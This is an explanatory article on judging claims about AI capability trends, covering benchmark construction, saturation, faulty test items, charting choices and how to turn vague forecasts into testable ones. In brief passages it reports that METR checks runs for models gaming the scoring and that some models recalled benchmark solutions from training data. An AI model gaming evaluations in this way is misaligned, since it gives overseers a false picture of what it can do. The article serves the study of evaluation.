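# Testing claims about AI capability trends against named benchmarks

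## What benchmarks and capability charts are

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, likens benchmarks to standardised school tests. A capability chart plots benchmark scores against model release dates, usually with a line through the best scores. People who say that AI is improving fast, speeding up or slowing down often have such a chart in mind. Checking their claims requires knowing how the scores were produced and who chose which scores to plot.

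The slope of these charts now bears on decisions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking and forecasting coding ability as an important part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI has warned elsewhere that flawed tests can misrepresent the safety case for a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, words one of its safety thresholds as a speed-up in AI progress. In February 2026 it published a risk report that dealt in part with AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. (METR is a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own.)

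Forecasters also make predictions in these terms. AI 2027, a public scenario of how AI might develop, implied a best score of 85% on one coding benchmark by the end of August 2025. A forum commenter, tdko, noted that month that the actual best was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to pay more attention to the slope of METR's best-known chart than to its latest point.

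### Two benchmarks

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to the *GPQA Diamond* results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models, the set contains questions that expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts got right. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that PhD-level experts score 65% and skilled non-experts score 34%, even with web access.

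In one of the questions, two quantum states last 10^-9 and 10^-8 seconds, and the test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let an observer tell them apart. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and for the shorter-lived of these two the uncertainty is a little under 10^-6 electronvolts. Only one option, 10^-4 electronvolts, is larger than that.

SWE-bench Verified is an agentic test, in which the model works in steps, running commands and reading the results, before it submits its work. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports and requests ("issues") in 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, SWE-bench, and their labels ruled out 68.3%, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests. The remaining problems are fairly easy by professional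 standards. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the screeners rated 39% of the problems as fixes of under 15 minutes and a further 52% as fixes of under an hour. Nearly half of the problems come from a single project, the web framework Django.

### From a task to a score

One SWE-bench Verified problem concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code used a variable before giving it a value. To test a model on this problem, an evaluator first has to specify both the model and its reasoning effort, since many models offer several levels. The evaluator then places the model in a harness, or scaffold, which is the software that gives it prompts, tools and a working environment during the test.

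*SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI (a research organisation that tracks AI progress), describes a harness that runs the model in a simple loop. The model receives the issue text and a copy of the project from before the fix. It takes one action, such as opening a file or running a command, gets the output, and takes another, up to a limit of two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), not counting cached input. Epoch cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history so that the model cannot look up the human solution.

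The model answers by editing the code, and the edit is graded by automatic tests that the model is never shown. Some of these tests failed before the original human fix and passed after it. For the SymPy problem, one such test checks that kernS returns the right expression. Other tests passed both before and after the fix, and they check that the edit hasn't broken code that already worked. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes, with no partial credit. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 problems, because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and publishes the share solved as the score.

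The chain is shorter on GPQA Diamond. In the version that Inspect Evals' *GPQA* documents, the harness sends a question, the model must reply with "ANSWER:" followed by a letter, and a program compares the letter with the key. Formatting can still affect the score. Epoch AI measured one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, at 15%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, because the model so often ignored the required format.

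A score on 198 questions also depends partly on luck. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error, a usual measure of that luck, is √(p(1−p)/n). Inspect Evals lists OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 65.2% from a single pass, which gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Vals AI lists the same model at 86.6%. The gap of 21 points is about six standard errors, which is too large to be luck, so the two set-ups must differ in some way. Because set-ups affect scores, SWE-bench keeps a separate "Bash Only" ranking for comparing the models themselves. On its main leaderboard, models run inside many kinds of custom systems.

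### Frontier models and saturation

A frontier model is one that scored at or near the best of all models available at its release date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023, although on an index kept by Epoch AI it now scores far below GPT-5.4 Nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models of 2026. Because "near" is imprecise, analysts often use a stricter rule. Under the rule that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls "SOTA on release" (SOTA stands for state of the art), a model qualifies only if it beat every earlier release. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026 with an index score of 161.6, does not qualify because Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5 in June. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap almost entirely, so the exclusion is weak evidence that Opus 5 is less capable.

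A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond has reached this point. On Vals AI's September 2026 list, the top 17 models scored between 92.4% and 95.5%, a spread of about six questions, while the standard error for a single pass at that level is three or four questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called it "clearly saturated" in May, and Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. When a line on a chart of these scores flattens near the ceiling, it is because the test has too few hard questions, and the line would flatten whether or not the models were still improving.

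A benchmark's ceiling can be below 100%. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, it found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published the audit in February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

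### The parts of a capability chart

How steady progress looks on a chart depends on the vertical scale. On a percentage scale, improvements near the top look small. A rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors but takes up half the height of a rise from 50% to 60%. A model's time horizon, which METR plots, is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR estimates that the model succeeds at a stated rate. Analysts usually plot time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps upward multiply the value by the same factor. Regular doubling forms a straight line on that axis, while on a linear axis the same values stay near zero for years and then rise steeply.

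The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale that Epoch estimates from many benchmarks. Its unit is arbitrary. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

The horizontal axis shows each model's release date, which is a poor guide to when the developer finished training it. Even release dates can be uncertain. Epoch AI dates the first Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April 2025 in one table and to 31 March in the data behind its frontier chart. Nine days hardly matter over three years, but they could matter to a claim that progress changed pace that spring. Because the index is estimated, the scores of older models can also change. The same two tables differ on scores too, with GPT-5.2 behind Gemini 3 Pro in one and slightly ahead of it in the other.

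A chart also depends on which models it includes. Epoch's frontier chart marks 23 record-setters out of a much larger number of releases. Because each one set a new record, the series can only rise, and a slowdown would appear as smaller gains or longer waits between records. Models can also be missing for practical reasons. When METR (2026) moved to a new task suite, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a different harness, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, warns readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026, it had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

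The fitted line is the analyst's summary of the points. The usual method picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points, and its slope is the rate of progress that people quote. Epoch estimates that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. These rates depend on the shape of line the analyst chooses. In its April 2026 study, Epoch tried eight shapes on four measures of capability and judged each by how well it predicted later points not used in the fit. Two separate straight lines, one for each kind of model, did best on three of the four measures. Several upward-curving shapes also did well, which a chart showing only the best-performing shape would leave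 out. Epoch concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate.

Error bars mean different things on different charts. Epoch's GPQA Diamond plots show one standard error either way, a range that should contain the true value about two-thirds of the time. For the ECI, Epoch gives 90% intervals, which would be about 1.6 times as wide on the same data. METR's intervals often span a factor of two in both directions, so an estimate of two hours is compatible with one hour or four. METR (2026) attributes this to having only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and lists the choice of curve as a further source of uncertainty. METR's chart has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

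### Who publishes charts, and what each can see

Developers see the most because they can test models that outsiders can't access, and they hold the transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during each attempt. They also evaluate their own models and choose which results to publish. Columbia University computer scientist Kathy McKeown cautions in *How Do You Measure AI?*, published in Communications of the ACM, that outsiders can only guess at the full range of benchmarks a company uses.

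There is some evidence that published benchmark scores are reported honestly. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight leading models with its own runs and found no statistically significant difference for any of them. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, however, so the comparison could miss small exaggerations. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, each by less than 3 points. The comparison also does not cover tests that a company ran but did not report.

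Transcripts matter because they can show whether a model worked out its answer or relied on memory, while the final score counts both as passes. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

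Independent evaluators have no product to sell, and they apply one procedure to many companies' models. METR makes six attempts at each task, searches the runs for cases where the model gamed the scoring, and has several people review the suspicious ones before computing results. That takes at least a week or two per model, which is one reason for the gaps in its chart. METR sometimes gets access to models before release. It keeps some of its tasks private, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole measurement. Epoch runs only the models it can access, which excludes those a company uses internally. It publishes transcripts for most of these runs, but for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it publishes only those for ten public questions. Epoch also collects results from other people's leaderboards, and says it knows much less about how those were produced.

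Forecasters and outside analysts mostly work with what the other two groups release. METR puts its analysis code and run data online, so anyone can redraw its trend line. One such attempt, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, was made without all the raw data, so it had to treat the human working times behind the chart as exactly known. It warns that the resulting intervals are too narrow.

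## From a vague claim to a testable one

Redrawing a trend line settles an argument only if the people arguing have said exactly what they expect it to show. The claim "AI coding ability will double next year" is too vague because it leaves out the test, the models and what counts as doubling. A year later, two people could look at the same scores and disagree about whether the prediction came true.

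### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, uses the clarity test to detect this sort of vagueness. The test involves an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every future fact, including every score anyone will record, but can't read the speaker's mind. A claim passes if the clairvoyant could settle it without asking what the speaker meant. The standard source for the test is Ronald Howard's *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988).

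A claim can sound technical and still be too vague to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, paraphrases it as two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress must be twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Given only that wording, the clairvoyant would have to ask how to measure progress, how many months make a rate "sustained", and how much contribution counts as "much". In November 2026 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded the same week that the company had probably already crossed it. They may weigh the evidence differently,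 but the wording is also vague enough to allow both answers.

### The parts of a testable claim

The clairvoyant would ask much the same questions about any claim about a trend. The table lists ten of them, with answers that turn "AI will keep improving at its recent pace" into a claim that passes the clairvoyant test. The predicted value and the alternative are Epoch AI's ECI rates for models with and without reasoning training.

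| Part of the claim | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | The ECI, with all scores from the edition that Epoch publishes on 31 January 2028 |
| Task subset | Every benchmark in the index |
| Metric | Best score at the end of the period minus best score at the start |
| Test conditions | Epoch's own, with each model at its highest-scoring reasoning effort |
| Models that count | Public releases from any developer |
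| Who reports the score | Epoch |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Predicted value | A rise of 14 points |
| Rival claim | A rise of 6 points |
| Refuting result | A rise of less than 10 points |

Each part prevents a particular dispute. Without a fixed version, the same model can score both above and below a threshold. OpenAI's o3 scores 146.76 in one of Epoch AI's ECI tables and 147.06 in another, so whether it "reached 147" depends on the table. The task subset matters when models have uneven strengths. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026), the forum writer Lizka compares two systems on FrontierMath. One solves about 40% of the problems in the three ordinary tiers and 20% of those in the hardest tier, and the other solves about 60% and 5%. Lizka thought this roughly matched two Gemini 3 models at the time. Either system could be called better at math, depending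 on the tier. Test conditions matter too. Two published GPQA Diamond scores for GPT-5.1 differ by 21 points, which is larger than many of the trends people argue about.

The choice of models can change the answer even when everyone accepts the scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, using the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI with internal benchmarks added. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the rate since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier one, but at 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic's public models alone would also fit a single jump with no lasting change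 of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. A forum user who redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

Those internal models are also a reason for a claim to specify who reports the score. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even METR did not have unrestricted access to them. The public may be unable to check a claim about them even if it passes the clairvoyance test.

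Leaving out the time period can make two different findings sound like one. Using models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that, with the speedup starting in April 2024. METR's "about twice as fast" compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, so METR's slow period falls almost entirely within Epoch's fast one. "The pace of progress has doubled" describes both findings, and a reader who saw it twice could easily think two groups had confirmed the same event. Even specialists can be imprecise about these dates, as when Cotra gives METR's comparison period as the previous twelve months, though it was about nineteen.

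The last three parts of the claim depend on each other. Almost any rise is consistent with "AI will keep improving", so a prediction is informative only if a rival predicts something else. The refuting result then has to separate the two predictions by more than the measurement error. In the worked example, Epoch's 90% intervals for recent leading models extend roughly 3 points either way. If the errors are independent, a true rise of 14 points would be measured as less than 10 about 6% of the time, which is tolerable.

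Some measurements are too imprecise to test a forecast. Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's 95% interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, later ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. All three forecast values lie inside that range.

### What "doubled" can mean

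Suppose a model family's score on a benchmark rises from 60% to 80% in a year. A writer can accurately report the change in at least three ways.

| Quantity | Before | After | Change | Headline it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 60% | 80% | Up by a third | "AI improves by a third" |
| Share of tasks failed | 40% | 20% | Halved | "AI twice as reliable" |
| Odds of success | 1.5 | 4 | Multiplied by 2.67 | "AI's odds of success more than double" |

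The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.8/0.2 = 4. None of the three readings is correct in general. Someone who pays for each solved task cares about the share solved, and someone who has to repair every failure cares about the share failed. A user who needs five tasks in a row to succeed would see a bigger change than any in the table. If the tasks are independent, the chance of five successes rises from 0.6⁵, about 8%, to 0.8⁵, about 33%.

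The ambiguity is worse in a forecast. If a model scores 60% and a forecaster writes that "performance will double", doubling the share of problems solved would require a score of 120%, which is impossible. Halving the failures would require 80%, and doubling the odds of success would require 75%. If the score then reached 77%, the forecaster could claim success because the odds had more than doubled, and a critic could object that the failures had not halved.

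The starting score also affects which measure makes a gain look largest. A rise from 10% to 20% doubles the share of problems solved but cuts failures by only a ninth. Someone who wants progress to look fast can quote successes while scores are low and failures once scores are near 100%, when a gain of a few points can halve them.

Because the ECI has an arbitrary zero, it is meaningless to say that a score has "doubled" or that one model is "twice as capable" as another. GPT-5's score of 150 is 1.15 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the two models would score 50 and 30, and the ratio would be 1.67 even though the models were the same. The subtraction would not change the differences between scores, so rates of improvement would stay the same. A claim that models are "improving twice as fast" can therefore be meaningful on the ECI.

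### Three loose claims rewritten

"AI progress is accelerating" could become the prediction that, in the ECI edition of 31 January 2028, a straight line through the 2026–2027 scores will be at least 1.25 times as steep as one through the 2024–2025 scores. Only public models that set a record on release would count. A ratio of 1 or less would refute the claim, and a ratio between 1 and 1.25 would leave it open. An equally reasonable version would keep the dates, models and ratios but replace the ECI with an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

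Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating can depend on the measure. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index, but a single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on the constrained conditions that WeirdML tests. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change in the trend.

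"Models are at PhD level" can be tested in two ways. The easy version uses GPQA Diamond. The claim holds if the best public model scores above 65%, the figure for PhD-level experts, in one pass through all 198 questions as run by Epoch, and fails otherwise. The best models now score above 95%, so the claim holds by this test. But a model could easily pass this multiple-choice test and fail the second one, which uses 200 assignments that scientists with doctorates normally do in their own fields. A model and a scientist each complete every assignment, and expert reviewers compare the results without knowing which is which. The claim holds if reviewers rate the best public model's work at least as good as the scientist's in at least half the comparisons, and fails otherwise. Lizka describes an existing benchmark, GDPval, that makes this kind of blinded comparison between models and people across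 a sample of knowledge work.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, uses GPQA to show how a claim can go beyond what was tested. It recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. It distinguishes a criterion such as accuracy at arithmetic, which can be measured directly, from a construct such as intelligence, which cannot. "Scores above 65% on GPQA Diamond" is a claim about a criterion, and a GPQA score alone does not establish a construct such as "graduate-level reasoning", a phrase that Anthropic has used about Claude.

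"Progress has hit a wall" might mean that new records have stopped or that they have become small. In the first version, no public model released in the six months from 1 January 2027 will beat the ECI record standing on that date. In the second, the best public ECI score will rise by less than 6 points over 2027, which is slower than the pace before reasoning models. If seven months passed without a record and then one model gained 12 points, the first version would be true and the second false. A steady run of small records totalling less than 6 points would make the first false and the second true.

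The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the end date. In Epoch AI's table, the ECI record went from 148.75 on 10 June 2025 (o3-pro) to 150.33 on 7 October (GPT-5 Pro). Between 10 June and 17 November, the record rose at a rate of 3.6 points a year, which looks rather like a wall. Gemini 3 Pro came out the next day with a score of 153.99, which raised the rate since June to 11.9 points a year. The gain up to 17 November was also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the data could not have shown a wall on that date even if there had been one.

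### Level, rate, change in rate and cause

A claim about AI capability can describe a level ("the best model scores above 65%"), a rate ("the best score rises 14 points a year"), a change in rate ("the yearly rise has doubled"), or a cause ("it doubled because AI now does much of the research"). Each kind needs more evidence than the one before, but people often move from one to the next in a single paragraph.

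Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose an evaluator scores the best model once a year, and each score has an independent standard error of σ.

- A level takes one score, with an error of σ.
- A yearly rate is the difference between two scores, s₂ − s₁, with an error of √2 σ, or about 1.4σ.
- A change in rate is the difference between two such differences, s₃ − 2s₂ + s₁, with an error of √6 σ, or about 2.4σ.

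With σ at 2 index points, the errors are 2, 2.8 and 4.9 points. A real slowdown from 14 points a year to 10 would be a change of 4 points, which is smaller than the 4.9-point error in measuring it. Testing more models shrinks all three errors, which is why Epoch and METR fit lines through many points, but the error for a change in rate remains the largest.

Claims about rates also require a point near the top of the scale to represent as much progress as a point near the bottom, while claims about levels require only a threshold. Lizka accepts that most benchmarks can roughly rank models and show when they pass a milestone, but doubts that their scores can show progress speeding up or slowing down. Benchmark designers choose the tasks, and if they happen to include many of similar difficulty, scores will leap when models reach that level. A 20-point jump on FrontierMath's 300 original problems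 means 60 more solved, which could reflect a broad gain in mathematical ability or one new skill that solves 60 similar problems, and the score alone can't show which.

A claim about what caused a trend needs evidence of what would have happened without that cause. The 2024 acceleration coincided with the first reasoning models, but Epoch AI notes that several changes came within the same few months. Models began to write out their reasoning, and developers used more computing power on each answer and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A trend line would bend the same way whichever of these changes was responsible.

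An experiment can isolate a cause, though not easily. METR (2026) reports that in its early-2025 study of software developers, using AI made tasks take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). By early 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but its follow-up experiment gave only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part and what they worked on, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

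METR had no such experiment for Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can therefore examine some of the evidence for a change in rate, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement about the cause.

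A claim about this cause also has to specify what AI has sped up. In a July note, METR (2026) started from an eightfold increase in code output at Anthropic. It assumed that the new code was as good as the old and that coding had taken half of a researcher's time. In a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results, the researcher's total output is then multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8, counting only AI's help with coding.

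Cotra works in the other direction, starting from a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributed one unit a year and compute growth stayed the same, algorithms would have to contribute three units, three times as much as before, to double the total from two units to four. Under slightly different assumptions the factor is 2.5, and Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3. Better algorithms require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps 10 for late 2026, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

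Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar conversion and estimates that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. All these figures depend heavily on the assumed formula. Even so, "AI makes AI research eight times faster" and "AI makes AI progress twice as fast" could both be true of the same company in the same month.

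### Precision and what is easy to measure

One objection to precise claims is that they tend to favour whatever is easy to measure. A forecaster who wants a clean result will choose a test with an answer key, and such tests are most common in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI acknowledges in its study that the three measures that showed acceleration are concentrated in those two fields, which developers have deliberately targeted and where automatic checking makes training easier. Progress on work that is harder to grade may not have sped up as much. Lizka would put less weight on the overall rate of progress and more on milestones and real quantities, such as how much people use AI and what they will pay for it.

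The usual reply is to name several tests in advance, including some in fields where grading is difficult, and a rule for combining them. "At least three of these four measures will accelerate" is as testable as a claim about one measure, and it stops the speaker from choosing the most favourable measure afterwards. Epoch did something close to this in its April study, when it chose its main measure of prediction error beforehand and also reported the one that gave a conflicting result.

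This works less well when the tests overlap. Lizka suggests that 20 benchmarks showing one trend may be worth about 3 data points, because so few are independent. By a standard formula, n measures with an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so a correlation of only 0.3 reduces 20 measures to the equivalent of about 3. A fifth coding benchmark therefore adds little support for a claim about AI in general, and a blinded comparison of scientific work would add much more.

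Measures other than benchmarks add evidence but need the same care. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* tracks the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. This revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and total growth accelerated largely because Anthropic came to make up more of the total. This can happen even if no single company's growth accelerates, so a forecaster who uses revenue has to say whether the claim is about the total or about individual companies.

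## Which benchmark and which version

In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath (gentic.news, *OpenAI GPT-5.5*). By June, it scored about 75% (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). In between, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected or removed many of the problems. A claim that names only the model and "FrontierMath Tier 4" could refer to either score.

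### How a benchmark changes under one name

Evaluators often run only part of a benchmark. A Princeton leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, uses 50 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems and lists GPT-4.1 at 44%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports 54.6% for the same model on nearly the whole set. With 50 problems the standard error is 7 points, so the gap could come from chance, the choice of problems or the harness. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, has had the same ambiguity, since it has offered sets of 80, 88 and 247 tasks for download.

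Some benchmarks have a public part and a private part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch published 10 of the 300 original problems and scores models on the other 290. Epoch's scores for OpenAI's o3 model differed from OpenAI's own early results, and Epoch lists as one possible reason that OpenAI may have used an older set of 180 problems. However, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked whether this access mattered and found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

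Epoch created the 50 Tier 4 problems in 2025 to expand FrontierMath's original set, now called Tiers 1–3. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, which comes to 48% across all the private problems. A journalist could accurately report any of these three figures as the model's FrontierMath score.

Corrections can change scores much more. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. These errors had hidden how much the models could do. Of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, 128 were faulty. If models could get no credit on any of those, the highest possible score was about 57%, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was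 much closer to the ceiling than it looked. (Some faulty problems probably did give credit, which would put the ceiling higher.)

Removing tasks can raise or lower a model's score. Terminal-Bench dropped eight tasks in version 4.0: two that all the latest models solved five times out of five, two that led to refusals, two with public solutions, and two with quality or compatibility problems. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks. If the maintainers remove two tasks that every model solves, the model's score falls to 68/98, or 69.4%. If they remove two that no model solves, it rises to 70/98, or 71.4%.

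Maintainers may also replace a task set with a fresh one. Merrill and Shaw (2025) released Terminal-Bench 2.0 as a harder and better-checked successor to version 1.0. One of the old tasks, download-youtube, depended on YouTube's live website, which kept changing its defences against bots. A solution that worked one day could fail the next, so the benchmark's difficulty could change while its files stayed the same. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved mathematics problems and a policy of retiring each problem once someone solves it. Epoch reports no percentage scores for that collection.

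### The history of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023, and many of its problems were unfair. In one, a user of the Python library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored a setting called copy. The hidden test required the fix to show a warning with the exact wording that developers agreed on after the report, in a discussion the model could not see.

In 2024, OpenAI had developers screen 1,699 of the problems. Three people reviewed each problem, and OpenAI excluded it if any of them had a serious complaint. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions. About 540 problems remained. OpenAI kept as many of the longest ones as it could and filled the remaining places at random to reach 500.

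GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so the increase did not come simply from selecting easier problems. But the screening probably removed some fair problems too, as OpenAI acknowledged. Roughly 32% of problems passed the screening. If GPT-4o solved 33.2% of those, it must have solved about 8% of the discarded ones to reach 16% overall.

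Developers then ran different subsets of the 500 problems. OpenAI left out 23 that would not run on its machines and reported scores on the remaining 477 for o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Epoch AI notes the omission for o3 and o4-mini in a newsletter on why benchmark scores are hard to compare. Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models.

On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, computing environments and token limits, named the result version 2.0.0, and retested key models. Their scores rose significantly, although the models and the underlying bug reports were the same. Epoch's default graph now shows only results from version 2.0.0 onwards. Someone who added the new scores to a chart saved in January would see a jump caused by the change in method.

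Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that the benchmark no longer measured progress at the frontier. OpenAI had run o3 on the benchmark 64 times to choose the 138 problems for its audit. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they found. Of the 82 or so faulty problems, about 49 had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail. One required a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentioned. About 26 had tests that were too wide, such as a SymPy problem that described one bug but had tests covering three. The other seven had other kinds of faults.

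OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite parts of some problems or their solutions. It concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and recommended that other developers stop reporting the scores.

Scores still rose past 84%, which is what a model would get by solving everything except the faulty problems. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% and Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have remembered or guessed requirements missing from the descriptions, or OpenAI's reviewers may have judged some of the tests too harshly. Until someone works out which, the last 10 points or so are poor evidence of better programming.

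### Scores with missing problems

When a developer leaves out some of a benchmark's problems, we can still bound the model's score on the full set. Suppose the benchmark has N problems, and the model tries m of them and solves k. Its full-set score lies between k/N (if it would have failed every missing problem) and (k + N − m)/N (if it would have solved them all).

A score of 70% on 477 problems means about 334 solved. On all 500, the score could range from 66.8% (334/500) if the model failed the other 23 to 71.4% (357/500) if it solved them. OpenAI published the lower bound for GPT-4.1, whose score drops from 54.6% to 52.1% if the missing problems count as failures. If they all counted as solved, the score would be 56.7%.

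A range this wide can affect a claim about a trend. OpenAI described the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% as a slowdown, but the first figure is GPT-5's score on 477 problems and the second is Claude Opus 4.5's score on all 500. GPT-5's score on the full set could have been anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, so the rise was between 4.8 and 9.4 points.

The extremes are unlikely. Epoch calculates that leaving out the 16 problems it skips would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the SWE-bench developers' leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. But missing problems sometimes differ from the rest. OpenAI published the names of the 23 it omitted for GPT-4.1, and only two come from Django, the source of nearly half the benchmark, while seven come from the plotting library Matplotlib. With that list, anyone who has another model's problem-by-problem results can make a better comparison by rescoring that model on the same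 477 problems.

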